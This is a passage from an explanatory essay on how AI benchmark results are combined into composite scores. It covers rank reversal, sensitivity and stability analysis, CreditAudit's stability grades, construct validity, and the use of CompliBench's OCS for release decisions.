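| EDAS | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| MOORA | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| VIKOR | 3 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| WASPAS | 1 | 2 | 3 | 14 |

A z-score is the number of standard deviations between a result and the average across models. The Borda count adds up a model's ranks on each metric.

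ComplEx ranks anywhere from second to fourteenth, depending on the scoring method. One likely reason is its result on the dataset WN18, where the correct answer is on average in position 3,623 of its list, while the other 19 models average between 156 and 808. Yet ComplEx is close to the best on WN18 by MRR, the average of one divided by the correct answer's position. A few answers placed thousands of positions too low can greatly worsen the average position but barely affect MRR. VIKOR gives half of its weight to a model's worst metric, and half of the WASPAS score is a product, so one very poor result counts heavily against a model in both. In the other five methods, good results can make up for it.

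DualE ranks first under six of the seven methods but does poorly on the dataset YAGO3-10, where it puts the correct answer first only 9.6% of the time, compared with 50.5% for ComplEx. A model's rank can therefore be robust to the choice of formula while its performance depends heavily on the dataset.

Across all 20 models, rankings depended heavily on the dataset, whichever method produced them. The average variance of a model's rank between datasets was about 14 under every method, or a standard deviation of nearly four places. Gul and Bhat also used four datasets to predict the ranking on the fifth. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings averaged 0.53 for the best method and 0.35 for the worst.

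In a second task, 12 models predicted the relation between two entities. All seven methods produced the same top three. The winner, FMS, had the best result on every metric and dataset, so any method that rewards better results had to rank it first.

Gul and Bhat recommend averaging z-scores, the method that did best overall on their five tests of scoring methods. Three of the tests measure how steady a method's ranking stays when the dataset changes, a metric is removed or the data become noisy. Steadiness alone is weak evidence for a method, because listing models alphabetically would get a perfect score on all three. The other two tests address this by comparing each method's ranking with the rankings on the separate metrics.

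In *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings*, Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov (2026) varied the datasets as well as the formula. They used results from MTEB, a large public benchmark for text embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can compare meanings. They combined five ranking methods with three ways of weighting the datasets, giving 15 schemes. To vary the datasets, they grouped those on which models performed similarly (with a correlation above 0.9), then picked one at random from each group. They did this three times and also used the full set.

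They examined five languages and nine kinds of task in detail. Only one model, llama-embed-nemotron-8b, was consistently strong across tasks in all five languages. The correlation between their rankings and the official leaderboard, which uses averages, depended on the task.

| Task | Correlation with the leaderboard |
|---|---|
| Classification | 0.93 to 0.97 |
| Matching translated sentences | 0.85 to 0.98 |
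| Retrieval | 0.50 to 0.92 |
| Clustering, English | 0.45 to 0.72 |

Many combinations of language and task had too few datasets for a proper test of robustness. German, Spanish and Hindi each had only one clustering dataset. With a single dataset, every scheme that rewards higher scores gives the same order, so agreement between the 15 schemes is not evidence of robustness. Gjorgjevikj and colleagues excluded the 798 of MTEB's 1,037 languages that have only one dataset.

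Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical multi-metric evaluation and visualization of LLM system predictive performance*, found much closer agreement. They ranked 15 code-completion systems in each of four programming languages by the average of three standardised metrics, then compared the results with TOPSIS rankings. The two rankings were identical for Java, Python and TypeScript. For C#, three pairs of adjacent systems swapped places. Other ranking methods also gave very similar results.

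Ackerman and colleagues take this as strong support for their averaging method. However, methods also agree when the metrics rank the systems alike, and then their agreement isn't evidence for any particular formula. The metrics here were the similarity of the completed code to the correct code, and the precision and recall of the names in it. These probably rise and fall together. In the knowledge-graph study, one metric sometimes contradicted the others, and the methods disagreed much more.

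### When other models change the order

Pool dependence means that a model's score or rank changes when testers add or remove other models. Under TOPSIS, for example, model A (accuracy 0.80, 20 answers a minute) narrowly beat model B (0.75 and 30) in the earlier comparison on accuracy and speed, and model C (0.60 and 60) came last. If the firm drops C, B beats A.

| Model | Closeness with C included | Closeness without C |
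|---|---|---|
| A | 0.528 | 0.397 |
| B | 0.523 | 0.603 |
| C | 0.472 | – |

Removing C reverses the order of A and B, although neither has changed. This effect is called rank reversal. It happens because TOPSIS divides each column by a number that depends on all the models, and C was by far the fastest. Without C, the speeds are divided by 36 instead of 70, so B's advantage in speed almost doubles, from 0.029 to 0.055, while A's advantage in accuracy grows only from 0.032 to 0.036. A vendor could therefore change the winner by entering a product that nobody would buy.

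Fixing the scales in advance solves this problem. If the firm divides every speed by 60 and always uses the same ideal and worst points (full marks and zero on both metrics), A scores 0.755 and B scores 0.731 whether or not C is included.

Adding a model can also reverse a ranking based on mean win rate. Suppose model X beats model Y on three of five benchmarks, so their win rates are 0.6 and 0.4. A tester then adds model Z, which is worse than both on those three benchmarks but falls between them on the other two. X's win rate stays at 0.6, but Y's rises to 0.7, which puts Y ahead of X.

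| Benchmarks | Order | X's win rate | Y's win rate | Z's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three | X, Y, Z | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Last two | Y, Z, X | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average of all five | Y, X, Z | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Y now leads X because of a model that is worse than Y on every benchmark.

This problem is an instance of a famous result about voting. Gjorgjevikj and colleagues describe earlier work that treats datasets as voters and models as candidates. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, no method that uses only the voters' rankings can meet all of these conditions:

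- It produces a consistent overall order for every possible set of rankings.
- If every voter prefers X to Y, X ranks above Y.
- The order of X and Y depends only on how the voters order those two.
- No single voter always decides the result.

The mean win rate breaks the third condition because its rankings depend on the pool of models being compared. Any leaderboard that uses only ranks must break at least one of the four conditions. For example, ranking models by a single benchmark satisfies the first three but makes that benchmark a dictator.

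Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to a plain average of accuracies, because an average uses the size of each gap as well as the order. The order of two models never depends on a third. But a gap of 0.1 on one benchmark has to mean the same as a gap of 0.1 on another. HELM, a group of leaderboards from Stanford University, originally ranked language models by mean win rate. Its newer HELM Capabilities leaderboard averages the scores instead, on a scale from 0 to 1.

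Putting scores on a common scale can make them depend on the comparison pool again. *The Token Efficiency Index* (Wong, Das and Dhami, 2026) scores how efficiently 39 organisations use AI tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. It uses three metrics, including the share of input that comes from a cheap cache. On each metric, the best organisation gets 1, the worst gets 0, and the rest fall in between.

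Suppose three organisations have cache rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, which are rescaled to 1, 0.5 and 0. If an organisation with a rate of 0.1 joins, the first two become 1 and 0.875. The gap between them shrinks from 0.5 to 0.125, so cache use counts only a quarter as much in a comparison of those two on the index.

Another metric is the share of tokens from premium models, which Wong and colleagues define as the most expensive third of the models in their sample. An organisation's score can therefore improve because other organisations start using more expensive models.

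CompliBench's RCS has fixed ideal and worst points, but it still depends on which models are tested because the covariance comes from the six tested models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's RCS for Task 1 under Brazilian law is 0.327. It would be about 0.36 if Zhang and colleagues had tested only the three strongest models, and about 0.40 if they had added a seventh model with 0.9 on all six metrics. Both shifts are larger than Claude's published lead of 0.027 over GPT-4o. A new model's RCS is therefore comparable with the published figures only if the tester keeps the original covariance.

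### A sensitivity analysis in steps

A sensitivity analysis tests many such changes together. The standard reference on composite scores is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). It separates two questions: how uncertain the final scores are, and which choices cause the uncertainty. For an AI benchmark, the analysis could go as follows:

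1. List the choices that another tester could reasonably have made differently, including weights, formula, conditions and models.
2. Set a plausible range for each choice before looking at its effect on the ranking.
3. Recalculate the ranking for many combinations of choices.
4. Record the highest and lowest rank of each model and how often each pair swaps places.
5. Measure how much each choice contributes to the variation.

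Step 3 includes combinations of changes because two changes together can have an effect that neither has alone. In CompliBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks sixth. It moves to fifth if the plain mean of the RCS values replaces OCS, stays sixth if only Singapore is left out, and moves to fourth with both changes.

The ranges in step 2 strongly affect the result. In *How Stable Is a PNT Resilience Score?*, Baweja (2026) tested a composite score for how well satellite-navigation systems withstand attacks. He simulated seven system designs in five situations and drew 2,000 random sets of weights for each. Under normal conditions, 22% of the draws produced a different winner from the most common one. Under each type of attack, about 1% did, because one design was clearly the best.

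When Baweja drew weights close to equal, the winner changed in 0.4% of draws, compared with 5.3% for the full range of weights. Anyone who reports that a ranking is robust should therefore state which weights they considered. Baweja notes that a single score is most reliable when one option is so dominant that the buyer hardly needs a score, and recommends publishing the range of ranks for each design.

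Wong and colleagues deliberately allow extreme weights in a method called Benefit of the Doubt, which gives each organisation the weights that suit it best. Seven of the 39 organisations got a perfect score, several of them with nearly all the weight on one metric, so a high score under this method is less informative than a low one. Applied to CompliBench's six RCS values, the method would give a perfect score to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, since each has the highest value in at least one column. The other three models are behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet in every column, so no set of weights could put them first.

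### Measuring how stable a ranking is

One way to summarize step 4 is to report the share of possible weights that produce the published ranking. *The General Stability of Ranking* (Chen and Jagadish, 2026) calls this share exact stability and illustrates it with three job candidates scored on aptitude and experience.

| Candidate | Aptitude | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| A | 97 | 95 |
| B | 99 | 89 |
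| C | 84 | 94 |

The order A, B, C holds as long as aptitude has between 25% and 75% of the weight, which is half of the possible range. Chen and Jagadish instead treat each pair of weights as a direction on a graph and measure the range of angles, which gives a stability of 59%. The result depends on whether equal ranges of weights or equal ranges of angles are treated as equally likely.

Exact stability can also be too strict. In another of their examples, a ranking of six candidates holds only when aptitude has between 47.1% and 48% of the weight, so its exact stability is about 1%. But just outside that range, the only change is that two adjacent candidates ranked third or lower swap places, which doesn't matter to an employer who wants to hire the top candidate.

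Chen and Jagadish therefore propose general stability, which gives partial credit to similar rankings. For each ranking that some weights produce, one multiplies its share of the weights by

e^(−distance from the published ranking)

and adds up the results. The user defines the distance. If it is zero for rankings with the same winner and infinite for all others, the measure becomes the share of weights that leave the winner unchanged. For CompliBench, that share is the 95% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the weights on the three laws vary.

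They caution that stability describes how robust a ranking is and shouldn't be the criterion for choosing one. A tester who picked the formula with the most stable ranking could end up measuring the wrong thing.

### Which choice matters most

For step 5, analysts often use Sobol indices. The first-order index of a choice is the share of the total variance in the result that the choice explains by itself. To calculate it, analysts average the result over all the other choices for each option of this choice, take the variance of these averages, and divide it by the total variance.

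CompliBench offers a small example, where the result to check is Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score minus GPT-4o's. The score can be either OCS or the plain mean of the RCS values, and it can include any two of the three laws.

| Laws included | OCS | Mean of RCS values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore and Canada | 0.046 | 0.032 | 0.039 |
| Brazil and Canada | 0.035 | 0.009 | 0.022 |
| Brazil and Singapore | −0.018 | −0.019 | −0.019 |
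| Average | 0.021 | 0.007 | 0.014 |

The six differences have a variance of 0.00066. The averages for the three pairs of laws have a variance of 0.00058, so the choice of laws has an index of 0.89. The averages for the two formulas have a variance of 0.00005, so the choice of formula has an index of 0.07. The remaining 0.04 comes from the interaction between the two choices.

For these two models, the choice of formula therefore matters much less than whether to include Canadian law in the comparison. The indices depend on which options the analysis includes, and a more extreme alternative to OCS would have given the formula a larger share. They also leave out sampling noise. To include it, a tester would redraw the test items at random for each combination, which requires results for individual items as well as the published totals.

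## Reporting one combined score or performance and stability separately

In CompliBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks ahead of GPT-4o overall when the results for Canadian law are included, but behind it when only those for Brazil and Singapore are. A single overall score hides this change, while a full table of results leaves readers to interpret it themselves. Testers therefore have to choose between publishing one combined score and reporting performance and stability separately.

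### The case for one number

The OECD and the European Commission, in their handbook on composite indicators, describe a long dispute between two camps. Aggregators believe that a summary figure can capture something real and attracts the attention of the press and policy makers. Non-aggregators would stop at a well-chosen set of indicators, mainly because they consider the weights arbitrary. Applied to AI models, the case for aggregating could run as follows:

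1. A buyer has to choose a model.
2. Choosing requires a ranking.
3. A published formula is more open to scrutiny than a buyer's private judgement.
4. A combined score stops developers from advertising only their best condition.

Most buyers choose one model, but the right choice varies because the same failure harms some buyers more than others. In *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores*, Steinle (2025) recalculated the results of eight older models on DecodingTrust, a set of tests that covers toxic language, privacy, robustness and other aspects of trust. GPT-4 came first when robustness had most of the weight, and Llama 2 came first when toxicity did or when all the weights were equal. Zhang and colleagues themselves advise choosing a model by which failure is less harmful. A badly ordered list of legal articles is tolerable if a human checks it, while a missed rare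 article carries more legal risk. OCS ranks the models the same way for all buyers, regardless of which failure matters more to them.

Steinle still recommends a single model, but the choice depends on the user. His method draws many sets of weights around the user's stated priorities, finds the best model under each set, and recommends the one that wins most often. Users who are unsure of their priorities can spread the draws more widely. This works for a buyer who can state priorities, but not for a public leaderboard, because the result varies with each user's priorities.

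Nor does choosing require a full ranking. A buyer only needs a winner, and some results don't support a consistent order at all. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, examined results for 23 language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. On formal logic, three of the models had these results:

| Model | Accuracy | Seconds | Output length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
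| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

If each metric counts as one vote, and faster and shorter answers are better, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 by two votes to one, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4. Gordienko and colleagues found cycles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects. A weighted average would break the cycle, but the resulting ranking would depend on the weights someone chose.

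They also describe conditions that rule out cycles. One is that the models can be ordered so that, on each metric, results peak at one point and get worse on either side. This held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they checked. Testers can run the same check before publishing a ranking.

Openness is a stronger argument for a combined score. Anyone can use CompliBench's public formulas to recompute OCS and find that the paper's summary names the wrong winner, but nobody can check a buyer's private judgement this way. A formula can still hide value judgements, though. RCS gives Acc@1 about four times the weight of MRR for one task and law, and readers can only find this out by inverting a covariance matrix. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, point out that the choice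 and weighting of components define what an index represents, so statistical fit can't settle whether those choices are right.

A more open option is to publish the separate results and let users choose the weights. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) models a benchmark in which each AI model has a profile of results and users request comparisons under their own weights. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), which tests how AI models affect people's wellbeing, shows why the separate results matter. GLM-5.2 ranked near the bottom on the pooled positive measures but had the best positive results on support for creativity. Another model, Terra, narrowly led a model called Luna, but their order reversed when the researchers left out either of two component benchmarks. The researchers recommend publishing aggregate scores with the results for each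 benchmark and a sensitivity analysis.

A combined score and a table covering every condition both stop developers from quoting only their best condition. A single score is an obvious target for optimisation, and OCS can even give developers an incentive to make their Task 2 results worse. The computer scientists in *The Trust Paradox* (2026) expected developers to game leaderboards, yet still used them as rough filters to narrow down a large choice of models. Developers can optimise for separate results too, but readers can see when one result has improved at the expense of another.

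The four premises therefore support using a single score as a first filter, or when a buyer knows the right weights, but they don't justify publishing that score without its components. The OECD and the European Commission warn that composites "may disguise serious failings in some dimensions" if their construction isn't transparent.

### CreditAudit

*CreditAudit* (Song, An and colleagues, 2026) reports performance and stability separately. The researchers varied the system prompt, which is the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user's question. The ten templates contained ordinary requests, such as answering with only the option letter, being concise, or checking the answer carefully, and none was meant to trick the model.

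They tested 13 models on three multiple-choice benchmarks: GPQA (graduate-level science), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU). Every model answered the same questions under every template. The calculation then has three steps:

1. For each template, average the model's accuracy on the three benchmarks.
2. Report the mean of the ten averages as ability and their standard deviation as fluctuation.
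3. Grade the models by fluctuation. The steadiest quarter get AAA, and the following quarters get AA, A and BBB.

The fluctuations ranged from 0.63 to 2.63 percentage points, and the cut-offs between grades were 1.30, 1.57 and 2.04. For applications that chain many steps, or where failure has serious consequences, Song and colleagues recommend requiring low fluctuation first and then choosing the remaining model with the highest mean. The mean can count for more if the prompt is tightly controlled and each question stands alone.

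| Model | Mean | Fluctuation | Grade | Rank by mean | Rank by stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-1.6 | 81.87 | 1.24 | AAA | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.13 | 0.72 | AAA | 2 | 2 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 70.77 | 0.63 | AAA | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 67.27 | 2.63 | BBB | 4 | 13 |
| GLM-4.5 | 66.80 | 1.51 | AA | 5 | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 59.13 | 1.30 | AAA | 8 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.20 | 2.04 | A | 12 | 10 |
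| Llama 3 8B | 30.17 | 2.09 | BBB | 13 | 11 |

The rule doesn't change the overall winner here, because Seed-1.6 has both an AAA grade and the highest mean. It does matter for a buyer who can't use the top models, perhaps because of their price. GLM-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite have almost the same mean, but GLM-4.5 fluctuates much less, so choosing it is easy to justify.

Preferring Qwen3-32B to Flash-Lite, as the rule does if it admits only AAA models, is much harder to defend. Flash-Lite's lowest average under any template is 63.3, and Qwen3-32B's highest is 61.0, so Flash-Lite did better under all ten templates. A composite that subtracted a multiple of the fluctuation from the mean would put Qwen3-32B ahead only if the multiple were above 6. Long chains of steps don't justify the preference either, since a model that is less accurate at every step falls further behind as the chain grows.

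The separate benchmark results give a better reason to worry about Flash-Lite. On MMLU-Pro it scored between 71 and 77 under eight of the templates but only 51 and 45 under the other two, where Qwen3-32B scored 57 and 61. Flash-Lite may have scored low because it answered in a format the scoring software couldn't read. It also had its best results on GPQA and TruthfulQA under the template that produced the 45, which offset much of the drop in its average. Its fluctuation is 11.07 on MMLU-Pro but 2.63 overall, so averaging the benchmarks first hides much of the instability the method is meant to detect. Song and colleagues also publish each benchmark's fluctuation and advise users to check the figure for the benchmark closest to their application.

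### How much the grades mean

CreditAudit's fluctuation also includes random variation between runs, because each model answered each question only once per template. The published scores are all whole percentages, which suggests 100 questions per benchmark, or 300 in total. If prediction noise had a variance of 0.09 per question, as in the earlier example, a model's average score would fluctuate by about √(0.09/300) = 0.017, or 1.7 points, even if the template had no effect. That is more than the median fluctuation in the study. Models that nearly always repeat their answers would fluctuate less. Running each template several times would separate random variation from the effect of the template.

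A standard deviation estimated from only ten templates is also imprecise. If the scores are roughly normal, the 95% interval for Kimi K2's fluctuation of 1.57 runs from about 1.1 to 2.9. That range includes all three cut-offs, so Kimi K2 could belong in any of the four grades. The gap between the steadiest and least steady models is too large to be chance, but many of the grades in between are uncertain.

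Song and colleagues checked whether some templates were harder for every model, and found that average scores were nearly the same for each template. Recalculating from their raw results gives template averages, across the 13 models, from 60.3 to 62.7. This range is small compared with the gaps between models' mean scores, but similar in size to many of the models' fluctuations across templates. Part of a model's fluctuation can therefore come from a template that is slightly harder for most models.

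Quartile grades also always put about a quarter of the models at the bottom, however stable they all are, and more data wouldn't fix this. If every fluctuation in the study fell to a tenth of its size, all 13 grades would stay the same, and a model that moved by only 0.26 points would still get BBB.

The grades also depend on which models are in the pool. Removing the three BBB models lowers the cut-off for the lowest grade from 2.04 to about 1.74, so Llama 3.3 70B and two DeepSeek models fall from A to BBB. Qwen3-32B also loses its AAA grade. A fixed limit, such as a fluctuation of 1.5 points, would avoid this, but someone would have to justify the limit by how much instability harms the user.

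Song and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover only multiple-choice questions and that buyers also need to consider cost, speed, safety and refusals. Their main argument for putting stability first is that one badly formatted answer can break an agent's chain of steps. This argument is plausible but unproven, because they didn't test agents.

### Four formats on the same results

Three invented models show how the choice of format affects a decision. The figures are accuracies under three laws.

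| Model | Brazil | Singapore | Canada | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 |

A model is dominated if another model is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Here B dominates C. The undominated set contains every model that no other model dominates.

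| Format | Result | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Composite (mean minus standard deviation) | B 0.68, C 0.65, A 0.57 | Cutting down a long list, or a purchase with agreed weights |
| Mean and standard deviation | A 0.75 (0.18), B 0.70 (0.02), C 0.65 (0) | Planning how much checking and testing a model will need |
| Minimum of 0.60 under each law | B and C pass | Procurement or licensing where every law must be covered |
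| Undominated set | A and B | A shortlist for buyers with different needs |

The composite puts B first, but a geometric mean would put A first, with 0.73 to B's 0.70. The mean and standard deviation show that A is uneven without showing where, so a firm in Brazil might reject A even though it is the best model there. Choosing by stability alone would lead to C, which is worse than B under every law.

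Minimum thresholds prevent a strong result under one law from making up for a weak one under another. They are also monotonic, meaning a better result can't make a model fail, provided they apply to the results themselves. With a limit on the standard deviation, a model could fail because some of its results improved. But thresholds don't rank the models that pass, and a threshold of 0.60 fails a model that scores 0.59 while passing one that scores 0.60.

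Noise makes that sharp line a serious problem. If each law has 77 questions, a model needs 47 correct answers to reach 0.60. If C's true accuracy is 0.65 under every law, it would pass each test about 80% of the time but all three only about half the time. A model with a true accuracy of 0.55 would pass all three less than 1% of the time. Tests with several thresholds can therefore reject many adequate models while admitting few poor ones. The test would need roughly 400 questions per law to give C a 95% chance of passing all three. A regulator may accept wrongful rejections to protect the public, but should decide whether to make that trade-off before the test.

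The undominated set requires no weights or thresholds, but it may leave too many models. Among ten models with unrelated results, an average of about three are undominated when there are two measures, and about five when there are three. In tests on two collections of trust benchmarks, Steinle found that removing dominated models never cut the list by more than 48%. About half of the undominated models were not the best under any of 100 million sampled sets of weights. He concludes that being undominated is a poor test of trustworthiness.

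That conclusion assumes that users value a weighted sum of the results. Suppose that on two tasks, model A scores 0.9 and 0.1, model B scores 0.1 and 0.9, and model C scores 0.4 on both. Model C never has the highest weighted sum, because A or B always reaches at least 0.5. But if errors are independent, C is the best choice for a user who needs both tasks done correctly in turn. It succeeds in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of jobs, compared with 9% for A or B.

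A report can also use these formats together. In the invented example, B is the only model that both passes the thresholds and is undominated, so a buyer who needs all three laws can choose it without a combined score.

### Evidence needed for procurement and regulation

A buyer or regulator who relies on a composite is making a claim about what it measures. Construct validity is the degree to which the score supports that claim. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences with a team of 29 experts. Only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each part of an ability separately if it has several, but accept that combining measures of the same concept can be useful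 when no single measure is adequate.

Score data can help show whether a composite combines measures of one ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two standard checks. Benchmarks of the same ability should produce similar patterns of scores (convergent validity), and those patterns should differ enough from the patterns for other abilities to tell the abilities apart (discriminant validity).

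In CompliBench, the six models' average RCS values for the two tasks correlate at 0.78. This is weak evidence of convergence because, with six models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.97. The metrics within Task 1 agree much more closely, but they all score the same ranked lists, and Mukundan and colleagues note that indicators may agree only because they share a measurement convention.

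A composite can also combine unrelated abilities, as a driving test combines eyesight and knowledge of road signs. Its components then don't need to correlate, but its designers have to explain why the job requires each one and why the weights are right. OCS is easier to defend on this basis, since an auditor may need both tasks under all three laws.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) sets out a procedure for justifying inferences from benchmark scores. Researchers first state exactly what they want to infer, then list the conditions that would make the inference valid and provide evidence for each one. If the inference is that a buyer should use a particular decision rule, the conditions go beyond good results on the original test questions to include robust performance on related problems and data, and scores that are informative across metrics.

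Applied to a decision based on OCS, the procedure might raise these questions:

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | What CompliBench provides |
|---|---|---|
| Does a higher score mean a more useful model? | A formula under which improvements never lower the score | A better Task 2 result can lower OCS |
| Are the differences larger than noise? | Intervals from resampling the code samples | Single figures in the results tables |
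| Do the weights match the cost of failures? | Estimates from auditors or affected users | Default weights |
| Will the result hold for other apps? | Tests on new projects | One collection of Android projects |

These questions matter more when a score has legal consequences. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that safety evaluation under the EU's AI Act and by the UK's AI Safety Institute depends partly on benchmarks being valid. A system could win approval by doing well on a flawed test even though its real abilities and risks differ from what the score implies.

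Mukundan and colleagues propose that institutions prepare a "Validity Case" for each claim that supports an important decision about people. It would state the claim, the evidence and assumptions behind it, the people and setting it covers, the events that would require a new assessment, and who is responsible for answering a challenge. They oppose averaging separate kinds of evidence into a single risk score if that would hide a serious weakness. If the evidence supports only a narrow use, the institution should permit only that use. For example, evidence that a model labels code well when a lawyer checks its work would not justify using the model to approve apps without a lawyer.

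*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes that a system should have to meet separate minimum standards to be authorised, so that high accuracy can't make up for weak human control. It also requires evidence for every score, because developers may optimise for any test that becomes a compliance target.

Composites also leave out whatever the original benchmark didn't measure. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, used a language model to check about 1,300 papers on agent benchmarks against the needs of public bodies. They looked for realistic, connected tasks from public-sector work and for measures of cost and fairness. No benchmark met all of the criteria. Cost appeared in 20.7% of the papers and fairness in 1.9%, and only one paper reported both. The language model agreed poorly with human experts on whether tasks were connected,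 but it was more lenient than they were, so this disagreement probably didn't cause the search to miss many suitable benchmarks. Rystrøm and colleagues advise public bodies to treat missing measures as limits on where a benchmark applies. OCS includes neither cost nor fairness, so a public body can't judge either from a high OCS.

*BenchRisk*, from Stanford AIMS Lab, applies composite scoring to benchmarks themselves. It rates the reliability of 26 benchmarks from 0 to 1, based on 57 ways a benchmark can fail and 196 ways to reduce those risks. Mean scores range from 0.115 to 0.706. A low score is a useful warning, but a buyer would still need to know which failures apply to their decision.

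### Using OCS to approve releases

Zhang and colleagues advise approving or blocking releases by OCS because they think an improvement shouldn't come from doing well on only one task or under only one law. However, they don't specify how low an OCS, or how large a gap between tasks, should block a release. They also acknowledge that their metrics and composites "do not by themselves certify legal adequacy or risk appetite".

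A safer procedure would compare the two versions on each task and law separately. The team would set a minimum for each result and a limit on how far it may fall, with an allowance for noise. The team could still use OCS to decide when to investigate, but a new version that improved on one task and lost nothing elsewhere would pass.

A team considering a move from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet would see OCS fall from 0.3295 to 0.2919, so a rule against any decrease would block the change. The separate results show that OCS falls because the newer model has a lower RCS in five of the six combinations of task and law. The largest drop, from 0.3270 to 0.2636, is in Task 1 under Brazilian law. A firm that operates in all three countries would have good reason to investigate before switching.

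A firm that operates only in Canada might decide differently. Under Canadian law, the newer model's RCS rises from 0.3998 to 0.4169 in Task 1 and falls from 0.4320 to 0.4281 in Task 2. The harmonic mean of the two tasks rises from 0.415 to 0.422. If the firm followed the OCS rule, it would reject the update because of results under two laws that don't apply to it.
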